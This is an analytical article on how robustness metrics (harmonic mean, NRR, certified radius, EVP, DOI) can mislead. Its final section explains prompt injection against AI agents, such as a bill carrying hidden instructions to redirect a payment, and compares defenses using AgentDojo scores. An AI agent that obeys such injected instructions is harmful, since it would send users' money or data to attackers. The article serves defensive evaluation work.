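Weighting $A$ and $R$ equally is reasonable if half of all inputs are attacks, because the mean is then the model's overall accuracy. An image the model always misclassifies then causes twice as many mistakes as one it misclassifies only under attack. If attacks are rarer, the weights could come from their actual frequency. But equal weights don't make accuracy and resistance to attack equally important, because $R$ already depends on both.

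To separate them, let $r = R/A$ be the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. The two scores become

$$\text{mean} = A\cdot\frac{1+r}{2}, \qquad \text{harmonic mean} = A\cdot\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The mean and the harmonic mean each equal clean accuracy multiplied by a factor that depends on resistance. For the mean, this factor runs from 0.5 to 1, so a model with no resistance still scores half its clean accuracy. For the harmonic mean, it runs from 0 to 1, which penalizes low resistance much more heavily. Clean errors count twice in both scores.

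### Do the scores expose one-sided models?

Devaguptapu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because a plain mean can hide one very low number. Gowda and colleagues make the stronger claim that a high NRR shows a good balance and a lower one suggests that a model favors one side. Published results support the first argument better than the second.

The plain mean hides vulnerability and can rank a model with no robust accuracy above a defended one. In Zhao and colleagues' results for MobileNet-v2 on Tiny ImageNet, the model with ordinary training has 62.09% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, for a mean of 31.05. The model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, has 43.81% clean accuracy and 12.82% robust accuracy, for a mean of 28.32. The harmonic mean reverses the ranking, giving 0 for the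 first model and 19.8 for the second.

However, the harmonic mean can also favor a useless model. In another test on Tiny ImageNet, a method called SCORE produced a model with 10.05% clean accuracy and 5.97% robust accuracy, so its training had clearly failed. Its harmonic mean is 7.5. The ordinary model in the same comparison has 65.03% clean accuracy but a harmonic mean of 0, because its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 0%. Hardly anyone would choose the SCORE model for real use, and the plain mean ranks it lower, at 8.0 against 32.5.

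Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so the harmonic mean protects against only one kind of imbalance, which is high clean accuracy with low robust accuracy. A model with 60% clean and 55% robust accuracy would have a harmonic mean of 57.4, slightly higher than the 57.2 of the adversarially trained MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-10, but it would make two and a half times as many mistakes on clean images.

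A higher NRR doesn't mean that a model is better balanced. Gowda and colleagues compare two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the strong Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack. One is trained with TRADES and the other with FAT, which adapts the strength of the attacks during training.

| Method | Clean | Robust | Gap | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.41% | 50.43% | 31.98 | 62.57 |
| FAT | 87.72% | 49.66% | 38.06 | 63.41 |

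FAT has the higher NRR despite a wider gap between its two accuracies. A model with 57% on both would have no gap and an NRR of only 57. NRR depends on both balance and overall accuracy, so the gap or $r$ is a better measure of how one-sided a model is.

### When a new method leads on only one score

Several papers claim progress on the trade-off because a new method has a higher mean or NRR than competing methods. Some of these methods improve one accuracy but lower the other, and whether they rank first depends on which score is used.

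Zhao and colleagues' method, B-MTARD, trains a small "student" network to imitate two larger or more specialized "teacher" networks. An accurate teacher guides the student on clean images, and a robust teacher guides it on attacked images. To stop either teacher from dominating, B-MTARD adjusts how confident the teachers' answers are and how much each contributes to the student's loss. RSLAD, the method with the closest mean score, uses only a robust teacher.

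Gowda and colleagues propose CURE, which starts with an ordinary model and trains it on clean and attacked images together. Each step updates only the weights that seem most important for the two kinds of image, to preserve what the model has already learned. LAS-AT, a rival method, uses a second network to choose the training attacks.

Wang and Liu propose RPAT, which encourages a model's outputs to change evenly as an image changes from its clean to its attacked version. For an image halfway between the two, the outputs should also be about halfway. They combine RPAT with an existing method, ReBAT, to make RPAT++. A competing method, KD+SWA, smooths the model's outputs and averages its weights during training.

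The table below compares each method with one competing method on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. The three pairs use different networks, so only comparisons within a pair are fair.

| Network | Method | Clean | Robust | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | **67.82** | 61.7 |
| ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 67.49 | **63.4** |
| WideResNet-34-10 | CURE | 87.05% | 52.10% | **69.58** | 65.2 |
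| WideResNet-34-10 | LAS-AT | 85.24% | 53.58% | 69.41 | **65.8** |
| PreActResNet-18 | RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% | 66.82 | **63.1** |
| PreActResNet-18 | KD+SWA | 84.06% | 49.82% | **66.94** | 62.6 |

The two scores disagree in all three pairs. By coincidence, each pair ties at almost the same weighting, with a point of robust accuracy worth about 1.2 points of clean accuracy. RSLAD, LAS-AT and RPAT++ are better for anyone who values robustness more than that, and the other three are better for anyone who values it less.

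B-MTARD has the highest mean of the nine adversarially trained models in its comparison but only the fifth-highest harmonic mean. It is clearly more accurate and less robust than RSLAD, a tradeoff that even a mixture of two existing models can achieve. Counting clean errors only once, by averaging clean accuracy with the share of correct answers kept under attack, also puts RSLAD ahead. B-MTARD keeps 53.8% of its correct answers and RSLAD keeps 60.7%, which gives averages of 71.0 and 72.3.

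Against weaker attackers, B-MTARD's advantage doesn't depend on the formula used to combine clean and robust accuracy. Square Attack needs no knowledge of the model's internals and searches for a successful change by trying different versions of an image. When it is limited to 100 queries on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD has a robust accuracy of 79.82%. Both this and its clean accuracy are the highest in the comparison. That is a good reason to use B-MTARD if attackers can make only a few queries, but not if they might have a copy of the model.

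CURE's rank depends on both the attack and the formula. In their main table, Gowda and colleagues calculate NRR with the C&W attack, and CURE comes first on WideResNet-34-10 with 67.60, ahead of LAS-AT with 67.19. When they repeat the comparison with AutoAttack in the appendix, CURE still has the largest sum of clean and robust accuracy but falls to third on NRR, 0.02 ahead of the much older TRADES.

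In the main text, Gowda and colleagues say that CURE is 10% better than FAT under AutoAttack. That 10% is a relative improvement, equal to 4.62 points, and FAT is one of the weakest methods in the AutoAttack column. TRADES and three other rivals have higher robust accuracy than CURE. A separate table, on how performance changes late in training, includes IDBH, a method that varies the training images more. On the same type of network, IDBH has 88.61% clean and 55.83% robust accuracy, so it dominates CURE. The tables that report NRR omit IDBH, so CURE's rank in them doesn't show how the two compare.

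KD+SWA's lead of 0.125 points over RPAT++ on the mean is too small to matter. Wang and Liu report these scores to three decimal places, but a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points on 10,000 test images, the usual number for CIFAR-10. Many of the figures for competing methods also come from other papers, so differences in training and testing could easily be larger than this lead.

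### Which checkpoint to report

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and then decide which one to report. This matters especially in adversarial training, because robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while clean accuracy continues to rise. In one comparison by Gowda and colleagues, plain adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18 gave these results under AutoAttack:

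| Checkpoint | Clean | Robust | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 82.50% | 48.21% | 65.4 | 60.9 |
| Last | 83.99% | 42.46% | 63.2 | 56.4 |

The choice of checkpoint changes both scores by more than the gaps between the rival methods above.

Zhao and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest W-Robust for each method. This is consistent with how they rank the methods, but selecting by robust accuracy or the harmonic mean might favor checkpoints that are more robust and less accurate on clean data. Their results therefore aren't strictly comparable with those from papers that select checkpoints by robust accuracy alone, even if the final scores use the same formula.

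Wang and Liu choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack and then report results against AutoAttack. An advantage of this method is that AutoAttack, the final test, plays no part in the choice. But very small differences in PGD accuracy can decide which checkpoint they report. When they added RPAT to MART, a kind of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, the chosen checkpoint had a PGD accuracy of 52.88%, compared with 52.87% for the last checkpoint. The last checkpoint was better on both measurements that enter the scores, with 75.95% clean accuracy and 47.30% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 75.44% and 47.03% for the chosen one.

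### Results that don't need a score

In most of the comparisons by Wang and Liu, the new method dominates the old one. They added RPAT to four existing training methods on each of three datasets, with a limit on the change to each pixel. Both accuracies rose in nine of the twelve cases, and these are clear improvements under any sensible score. In the other three, one accuracy rose and the other fell:

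| Original method and dataset | Change in clean | Change in robust | Change in mean | Change in NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | −2.49 | +0.33 | −1.08 | −0.46 |
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-100 | +1.66 | −0.14 | +0.76 | +0.17 |

Only for TRADES do the two scores disagree about whether RPAT helped, and there the changes are tiny.

The evidence for RPAT++ is strongest on WideResNet-34-10, where it has 86.76% clean and 54.97% robust accuracy and dominates eight of its twelve rivals. The other four have higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. The closest is KD+SWA, with 0.69 points more clean accuracy and 1.38 points less robust accuracy. On these figures, RPAT++ is the best choice for anyone who values a point of robust accuracy at more than half a point of clean accuracy. This threshold is more informative than RPAT++'s first place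 on both the mean and the harmonic mean, because readers can compare it with their own needs.

Wang and colleagues report even larger gains for DUCAT, which gives every class a "dummy" partner. The model can label an attacked image of a cat as either "cat" or "dummy cat", and the system then converts "dummy cat" to "cat". The training labels put most of the weight on the original class for clean images and on the dummy class for attacked images, with some weight on the other class in the pair. This is meant to let the model stop treating clean and attacked images as identical.

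Wang and colleagues added DUCAT to four training methods on three datasets, and clean and robust accuracy both rose in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is TRADES on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose by 0.55 points but clean accuracy fell by 1.93, which lowered both the mean and NRR. This result contradicts their claim in the main text that DUCAT significantly improves both accuracy and robustness for every method on every dataset.

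When both accuracies rise, the combined scores don't show how much each one rose. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 56.56% to 70.71% but robust accuracy only from 25.02% to 25.20%. The mean rose by 17.6% and NRR by 7.1%. The gain in clean accuracy is valuable for ordinary users, but someone who saw only the increases in the mean and NRR might think the model had also become much harder to attack.

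On CIFAR-10, DUCAT raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by almost 12 points, from 46.74% to 58.61%, and clean accuracy by almost 6. Wang and colleagues themselves report that the best robust accuracy in the field had risen by only about 1% a year since 2018, so a gain this large needs particularly careful testing. An attack that treats "cat" and "dummy cat" as different answers might stop after changing one into the other, even though the system would still be correct. A stronger attack would look for a change that makes another class score higher than both.

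A related problem appears in a toy version of DUCAT that Wang and colleagues designed to fail, to show why each image needs some weight on both its original class and its dummy class. It assigned clean images only to the original classes and attacked images only to the dummy classes. It did very well on clean images and against the 10-step PGD attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. With only the PGD results, this version would have looked like a major advance on both the mean and NRR.

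## Averages over perturbation size and the average certified radius

The robust accuracies above hold only for the attacks that produced them and for one limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Randomized smoothing removes the dependence on a particular attack. For each image, it gives a certified radius, the distance within which no attack can change the model's answer. Researchers often rank methods by the average certified radius (ACR) over the test images, which can rise a lot while clean accuracy falls.

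### How randomized smoothing works

Smoothing can use any trained classifier, called the base classifier. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Make many noisy copies of the image, often 100,000, by adding random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Have the base classifier label every copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a new noisy copy would get that label. The bound may be wrong with a small probability $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
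4. If $p$ is above one half, convert it into a radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The two clouds overlap, so a small enough move can't remove the label's majority. In the worst case, the label's share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which is above one half when $d$ is less than $R$.

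With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is enough to change all 3,072 color values by about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Accuracy and robustness in one average

For $n$ test images, ACR is

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the smoothed answer for } x_i \text{ is correct}]$$

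A misclassified image counts as a radius of zero, however stable the wrong answer is. ACR therefore equals clean accuracy times the average radius of the correctly classified images. As with the product score, a large enough gain in one factor can make up for any loss in the other.

The average certified radius (ACR) is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius $r$. Certified accuracy at $r$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$, so the curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as $r$ grows. A correctly classified image with a radius of 0.01 adds as much to clean accuracy as one with a radius of 3, but only 1/300 as much to ACR.

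### A constant classifier can score well

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using ACR. It proves that a classifier which gives every image the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR.

All $N$ noisy copies of an image then get the same label. A label with probability $p$ would come up $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, so the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/N}$. With $K$ classes of equal size, the constant classifier is right on one image in $K$, and its ACR is

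$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit. To exceed a target $M$, the number of copies must satisfy

$$N > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log \Phi(MK/\sigma)}$$

With two classes, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, 301 copies are enough for an ACR above 1. (The published proof has this fraction upside down, which would give only 2 copies.)

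Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one whose base classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of each image. The majority vote makes the second classifier right on every image, while the constant one is right on half. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last row applies the same formulas to the usual 100,000 copies.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, classifier with 100% clean accuracy |
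|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | **1.91** | 1.26 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. The ACR values are correct, because no attack can change the constant classifier's answers. But few people would choose it, because it is wrong on half of all ordinary inputs.

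The theorem matters less when there are more classes. On a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, a constant classifier with $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 copies has an ACR of 0.38, well below the scores of real models. It would need about $4 \times 10^{17}$ copies of each image to reach 0.844, the best ACR that Sun and colleagues report at that noise level. A constant classifier is therefore unlikely to win a published comparison on CIFAR-10, but the number of copies still affects the scores of real models. With 10,000 copies no radius can exceed 3.2σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000.

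The ACR also depends on the method of certification. The formula above in effect assumes that all the remaining copies go to a single rival label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses the probabilities of the two most common labels. If these are 45% and 20%, it gives a radius of 0.36σ before any allowance for sampling error, while the simpler formula gives none. Two ACRs are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula, the same $\alpha$ and the same number of copies.

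### Easy inputs count most

Even with these settings fixed, ACR gives very different weights to equal improvements in the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of an image. The table shows how the radius depends on this accuracy for one image, with $\sigma = 1$ and no sampling error.

| Accuracy on noisy copies | Radius | Rate at which the radius grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
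| 0.90 | 1.28 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 38 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 |

At the highest accuracy that 100,000 copies can certify, the radius grows more than 1,000 times as fast as at 0.5. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising one image's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising another's from 0 to 0.76. Only the second change corrects a wrong answer. Raising an image's accuracy from 0.1 to 0.4 adds no radius.

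This doesn't prove that researchers raised ACR by neglecting hard images, since going from 0.99 to 0.999 may be difficult. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at published training methods.

### What training did to hard images

Gaussian training, the standard way to train a base classifier for smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Later methods changed this to increase the certified radius. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that changed the base model and claimed the best results. Eight reported the average certified radius (ACR), and seven of those made that claim without having higher certified accuracy at every radius.

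On CIFAR-10, the later methods produced more images with an accuracy under noise close to 0, and more with an accuracy close to 1, than Gaussian training did. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each image influenced the model's weights. With Gaussian training, easy images (those with an accuracy under noise above 0.5) had 0.45 times as much influence as hard ones. With CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR, they had 4.28 times as much.

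They then tried to raise ACR by concentrating on easy images deliberately, with three changes to Gaussian training:

- Partway through training, they discarded images on which the model did badly under noise. This left 91% of the training images at $\sigma = 0.25$, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0.
- They reweighted the rest, so that images with a larger radius came up more often.
- They searched for noise that would fool the model, keeping its overall size the same. This affects mostly easy images, because ordinary noise already fools the model on hard ones.

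The ACRs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.523 | 0.672 | 0.736 |
| All three changes | **0.564** | **0.760** | **0.844** |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 |

Discarding and reweighting alone do not reach the best ACR. Combining all three changes does, although the lead is clear only at $\sigma = 1.0$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the combination's ACR averaged 0.5613 over three training runs, slightly below that of CAT-RS.

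The results at $\sigma = 1.0$ show what the higher ACR consists of:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | **51.5%** | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 43.2% | **37.2%** | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| All three changes | 42.0% | 36.5% | **31.1%** | **20.6%** |

Compared with Gaussian training, the three changes raise ACR by 58% and lower clean accuracy by 9.5 points. The average radius of a correctly classified image almost doubles, from 1.04 to 2.01. ACR doesn't help people choose between the two models. Those who expect large perturbations may well prefer the new one, but those who expect mostly ordinary images should not.

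Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes with the search for harmful noise. With only discarding and reweighting, clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of Gaussian training at the two lower noise levels and 2.7 points below it at the highest. Certified accuracy was higher than with Gaussian training at every radius above zero in the paper's tables. So ignoring images that the model would probably have got wrong anyway seems to have been a fairly good way to train, on average. But the average doesn't show which images training ignored. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns certain people's faces.

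A higher ACR does not always come with lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 1.0$, CAT-RS matches the 43.6% clean accuracy of Gaussian training and has higher certified accuracy at all seven other radii. This is an exception to Sun and colleagues' claim that every current method sacrifices hard inputs, though they acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii.

### Reporting the whole distribution

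Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of the base classifier's accuracy under noise instead of ACR. A curve shows the share of test images on which this accuracy reaches at least each level from 0.5 to 1. One model is better than another only if its curve is higher throughout.

In the two-class example, the constant classifier's curve is flat at 50%. The other classifier's curve is at 100% up to a level of 0.9 and then drops to zero, so that classifier is better up to 0.9 and the constant classifier is better beyond it.

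Readers can also use the curve to calculate certified accuracy for a different number of noisy copies without running the model again. For example, a phone might be fast enough to process only 100 copies. With that many copies, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires an accuracy under noise of about 0.81. The model with all three changes reaches this on 31.6% of images, while with 100,000 copies it certifies 36.5%.

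The drawback is that in many pairs of models, neither is better at every level. For every $\sigma$, Gaussian training is best at levels from 0.5 to about 0.65, so no later method beats it at all levels. The curves are also comparable only at the same $\sigma$, because doubling the noise doubles the radius for the same accuracy.

When the number of copies is fixed, Sun and colleagues suggest choosing a radius and reporting the highest certified accuracy at that radius across noise levels. In their CIFAR-10 results, the best model uses $\sigma = 0.25$ at radius 0, 0.5 at radius 1 and 1.0 at radius 2. Delattre and colleagues present their main results as curves of certified accuracy against radius, so readers can pick the radius that matters to them.

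### Expected viable performance

Other scores average over perturbation size using measured attacks instead of proofs. They don't use noisy copies, so adding more copies can't raise them as it can raise a certified radius. They do depend on the strength of the attack, and a better attack can only lower measured robustness.

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, start from the idea that a model below some level of accuracy is useless, so its robustness there is worth nothing. Write $a(\delta)$ for accuracy when the attacker may make changes of size $\delta$. Expected viable performance, or EVP, is the area under this curve up to the size $D_\tau$ at which accuracy falls below a threshold $\tau$:

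$$\text{EVP} = \int_0^{D_\tau} a(\delta)\,d\delta$$

Clean accuracy is the start of the curve, $a(0)$. EVP combines an average with a minimum requirement, because a model whose clean accuracy is below the threshold scores zero.

Which model ranks first can depend on the threshold. McCoppin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary model ranked first when the threshold was above about 95%, and the model trained against the smallest changes ranked first between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, models trained against larger changes ranked first.

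They recommend setting the threshold from the costs and benefits of the application, which is sensible. Their default values are less useful because they depend only on the number of classes: 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. With the last default, a photo classifier that is wrong 98% of the time would count as viable, which hardly anyone would accept.

EVP avoids the constant-classifier problem if the threshold is higher than the share of the largest class. With ten equal classes and a threshold of 25%, a constant classifier scores zero. But if 80% of the images in a two-class test belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class stays above the default threshold of 75% at every perturbation size, and its area keeps growing as the tester extends the range. The accuracy-robustness area, an earlier score that McCoppin and colleagues describe, counts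 only accuracy above chance, so a constant classifier gets no credit when the classes are equal in size.

Very easy images also affect EVP less than they affect ACR, since no image counts beyond $D_\tau$. However, EVP can jump suddenly at the threshold. Suppose two models have the same accuracy up to a perturbation size of 0.5, then level off at 71% and 69% until a size of 2. With a threshold of 70%, the range from 0.5 to 2 adds 1.065 to the first model's EVP and nothing to the second's, although their accuracies there differ by only two points.

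### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, average the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. For each image, they take the probability that the model gives to the correct class and subtract the highest probability that it gives to any other. This margin counts as zero if it is negative. An attack pushes it as low as possible at ten sizes up to a fixed limit, and the adversarial hypervolume is roughly the average over sizes and images. (It is different from the hypervolume of a frontier between clean and robust accuracy.)

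Clean accuracy affects the score only indirectly, because an image that the model misclassifies without an attack has a margin of zero. The range ends at a standard limit, such as a change of 8 to each pixel value. The score avoids the two main objections to ACR, because a constant classifier on ten equally sized classes can't score above 0.10 and no image can count for more than 1.

But confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, as these CIFAR-10 results from Guo, Gong and colleagues show:

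| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their ResNet-18 | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| The same without computer-generated training images | 86.60% | 40.84% | **0.563** |
| A WideResNet-28-10 from another team | **92.44%** | **72.35%** | 0.429 |

Hypervolume is highest for the model that is worst on both accuracies and lowest for the model that is best on both. Guo, Gong and colleagues noticed that hypervolume rose when they left out the generated images, and suggest that the model became overconfident. They conclude that researchers need both robust accuracy and hypervolume.

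Ranking defenses by hypervolume alone would be a mistake, because a developer can raise it by rescaling the model's outputs to make every answer more confident, without changing any answer. If the model were completely confident in every answer, the hypervolume would equal the average accuracy over the range of perturbation sizes, which is a better measure.

### The Defense Optimality Index

The usual test of robust accuracy at one perturbation size can also mislead, because the accuracy curves of two models may cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at a range of sizes, with size measured as the overall change to the image. Seventeen defenses moved at least five places in the ranking as the size changed. In July 2026, the researchers proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank defenses without choosing a size.

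They run a set of attacks that search for the smallest change that makes each model misclassify each image. They then imagine an ideal defense that matches the most resistant model on every image. DOI divides the area under a model's accuracy curve by the area under the ideal defense's curve:

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{area under the model's curve}}{\text{area under the ideal defense's curve}}$$

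Both curves start at clean accuracy. The range ends where the ideal defense's accuracy reaches zero, and every real model's accuracy is also zero at that point. The area under a model's curve is therefore the average size of the smallest successful change, with misclassified images counted as zero. This average has the same form as ACR, with measured distances in place of certified radii. DOI ranks models by this average because the denominator is the same for every model. Adding a better defense to the comparison can lower the other models' scores but can't change their order.

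DOI therefore still favors easy images, though less than ACR does, because it uses measured distances instead of a formula that rises steeply near certainty. DOI is also undefined for a constant classifier, because no change can fool such a model on images of the class it always predicts, so the ideal defense's accuracy never reaches zero. Scionis and colleagues test only real defenses, where this doesn't arise. A related problem could arise, however, because all their attacks follow the model's gradients, so a defense that hides its gradients could appear to withstand very large changes. They acknowledge that their attacks don't evaluate such defenses faithfully.

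The amount of computation often doesn't affect the ranking. When Scionis and colleagues gave the attacks 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, the ranking stayed the same in six of eight comparisons.

When the attacker's limit applies to each pixel on CIFAR-10, a defense labeled C6 has the highest DOI, 87.7%, followed by C4 with 83.8%. At the standard limit of 8 out of 255, C4 has the higher robust accuracy, 67.9% compared with 66.7%, a difference of only 12 of the 1,000 test images. C6 must do better at some other sizes, but DOI doesn't show whether these are small changes that an attacker could hide or large ones that anyone would notice. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. C6 also falls from first place to sixteenth when the limit applies to the overall change instead of to each pixel.

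### Where the range ends

Two hypothetical models, Broad and Narrow, show how the range affects these scores, much as it affects TrojanZoo's area for backdoor attacks. Broad classifies 90% of images correctly and still does so after changes of up to 6/255. Narrow classifies only 50% correctly, all of which Broad also gets right, but it still does so after changes of up to 12/255. Both models are completely confident in every answer.

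| Score | Broad | Narrow | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smallest successful change | 5.4 | 6.0 | Narrow |
| DOI, with only these two models | 64% | 71% | Narrow |
| EVP with a threshold of 25% | 5.4 | 6.0 | Narrow |
| EVP with a threshold of 70% | 5.4 | 0 | Broad |
| Hypervolume up to a change of 8 | 0.675 | 0.500 | Broad |
| Hypervolume up to a change of 16 | 0.338 | 0.375 | Narrow |

With a fixed limit, Broad scores higher when the limit is below 10.8, and Narrow scores higher when it is above. If people would notice any change larger than 8, Narrow's resistance to changes between 8 and 12 has little value. A score that counts it could lead someone to choose Narrow, which is wrong on half of all ordinary images.

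## Net Resilient Performance in tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, edit files or make payments. Several tests of agents report Net Resilient Performance (NRP), which is utility multiplied by one minus the attack success rate (ASR). But one benchmark uses the agent's utility without an attack and another uses its utility under attack, and this choice can determine which defense ranks first.

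### Prompt injection and AgentDojo's three measurements

Most of these tests use prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text the agent reads while working for a user. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill to which an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. The model receives the request and the bill as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which parts are instructions.

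AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases, each with an attacker's goal hidden in something the agent reads during a task. Researchers take three measurements from it:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack
- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task
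- ASR, the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

Utility under attack and attack success rate (ASR) don't have to add up to 100%. An agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker, or it can do neither.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, report all three measurements for a defense that works outside the agent. Kairos checks every file change and network request. It allows those whose important values, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source. It holds most of the others while the agent continues, and another language model then decides whether to release them. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut ASR from 47.0% to 2.7% and raised utility under attack from 59.8% to 69.5%. Benign utility was 82.7% without a defense and 85.1% with Kairos, but each figure has a standard error of almost 4 points because it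 comes from a single run of 97 tasks. Kairos therefore probably doesn't reduce benign utility by much, but the difference is too small to show that it improves it.

### Utility with or without an attack

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, introduced NRP as a way to choose a language model for an agent. Write $U_b$ for benign utility and $U_a$ for utility under attack. Their version uses benign utility:

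$$\text{benign NRP} = U_b\,(1-\text{ASR})$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, kept the name and changed the utility:

$$\text{attacked NRP} = U_a\,(1-\text{ASR})$$

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Some attacks in this benchmark offer the agent a malicious tool that looks like a useful one. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that benign utility is a poor measure of how an agent handles such a choice, because the agent faces it only under attack.

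That is a good reason to measure utility under attack, but a weaker reason to leave out benign utility, since most agents probably spend most of their time on ordinary work. Benign NRP, in turn, leaves out utility under attack. Suppose a defense stops the agent whenever, and only when, it detects an injection. If benign utility is 85% and ASR is zero, benign NRP is 0.85, even though anyone who can get a suspicious sentence into the agent's input can stop it from working. Attacked NRP would be zero if the defense detected every injection before the agent finished the task.

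Hempel and colleagues use benign NRP, and their published scores match that formula. The table below gives percentages for GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, with both NRP columns calculated from the three measurements. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, and spotlighting marks that text as data. The detector is a classifier for injected instructions. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tool calls the task allows. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted, so injected text can't change the plan.

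| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR | Benign NRP | Attacked NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 43.8 | 31.7 |
| Sandwiching | 87.6 | 63.7 | 44.6 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| Spotlighting | 81.7 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| Detector | 40.1 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| Progent | 78.2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 69.2 | 51.0 |
| CaMeL | 38.0 | 40.7 | 0.2 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| Kairos | 85.1 | 69.5 | 2.7 | **82.8** | **67.6** |

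Kairos ranks first on both versions. It also does better than no defense, spotlighting, the detector and Progent on all three measurements, which is stronger evidence than any combined score. Only sandwiching has higher benign utility, and only CaMeL has a lower ASR.

CaMeL ranks sixth of seven on benign NRP, below using no defense, but third on attacked NRP.

The version matters even more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Hempel and colleagues ran Kairos there with GPT-4o and took the other results from AgentDyn's own publication. The NRP columns are again arithmetic:

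| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR | Benign NRP | Attacked NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Sandwiching | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 | 43.6 | **38.6** |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Kairos | 51.7 | 37.1 | 1.7 | **50.8** | 36.5 |

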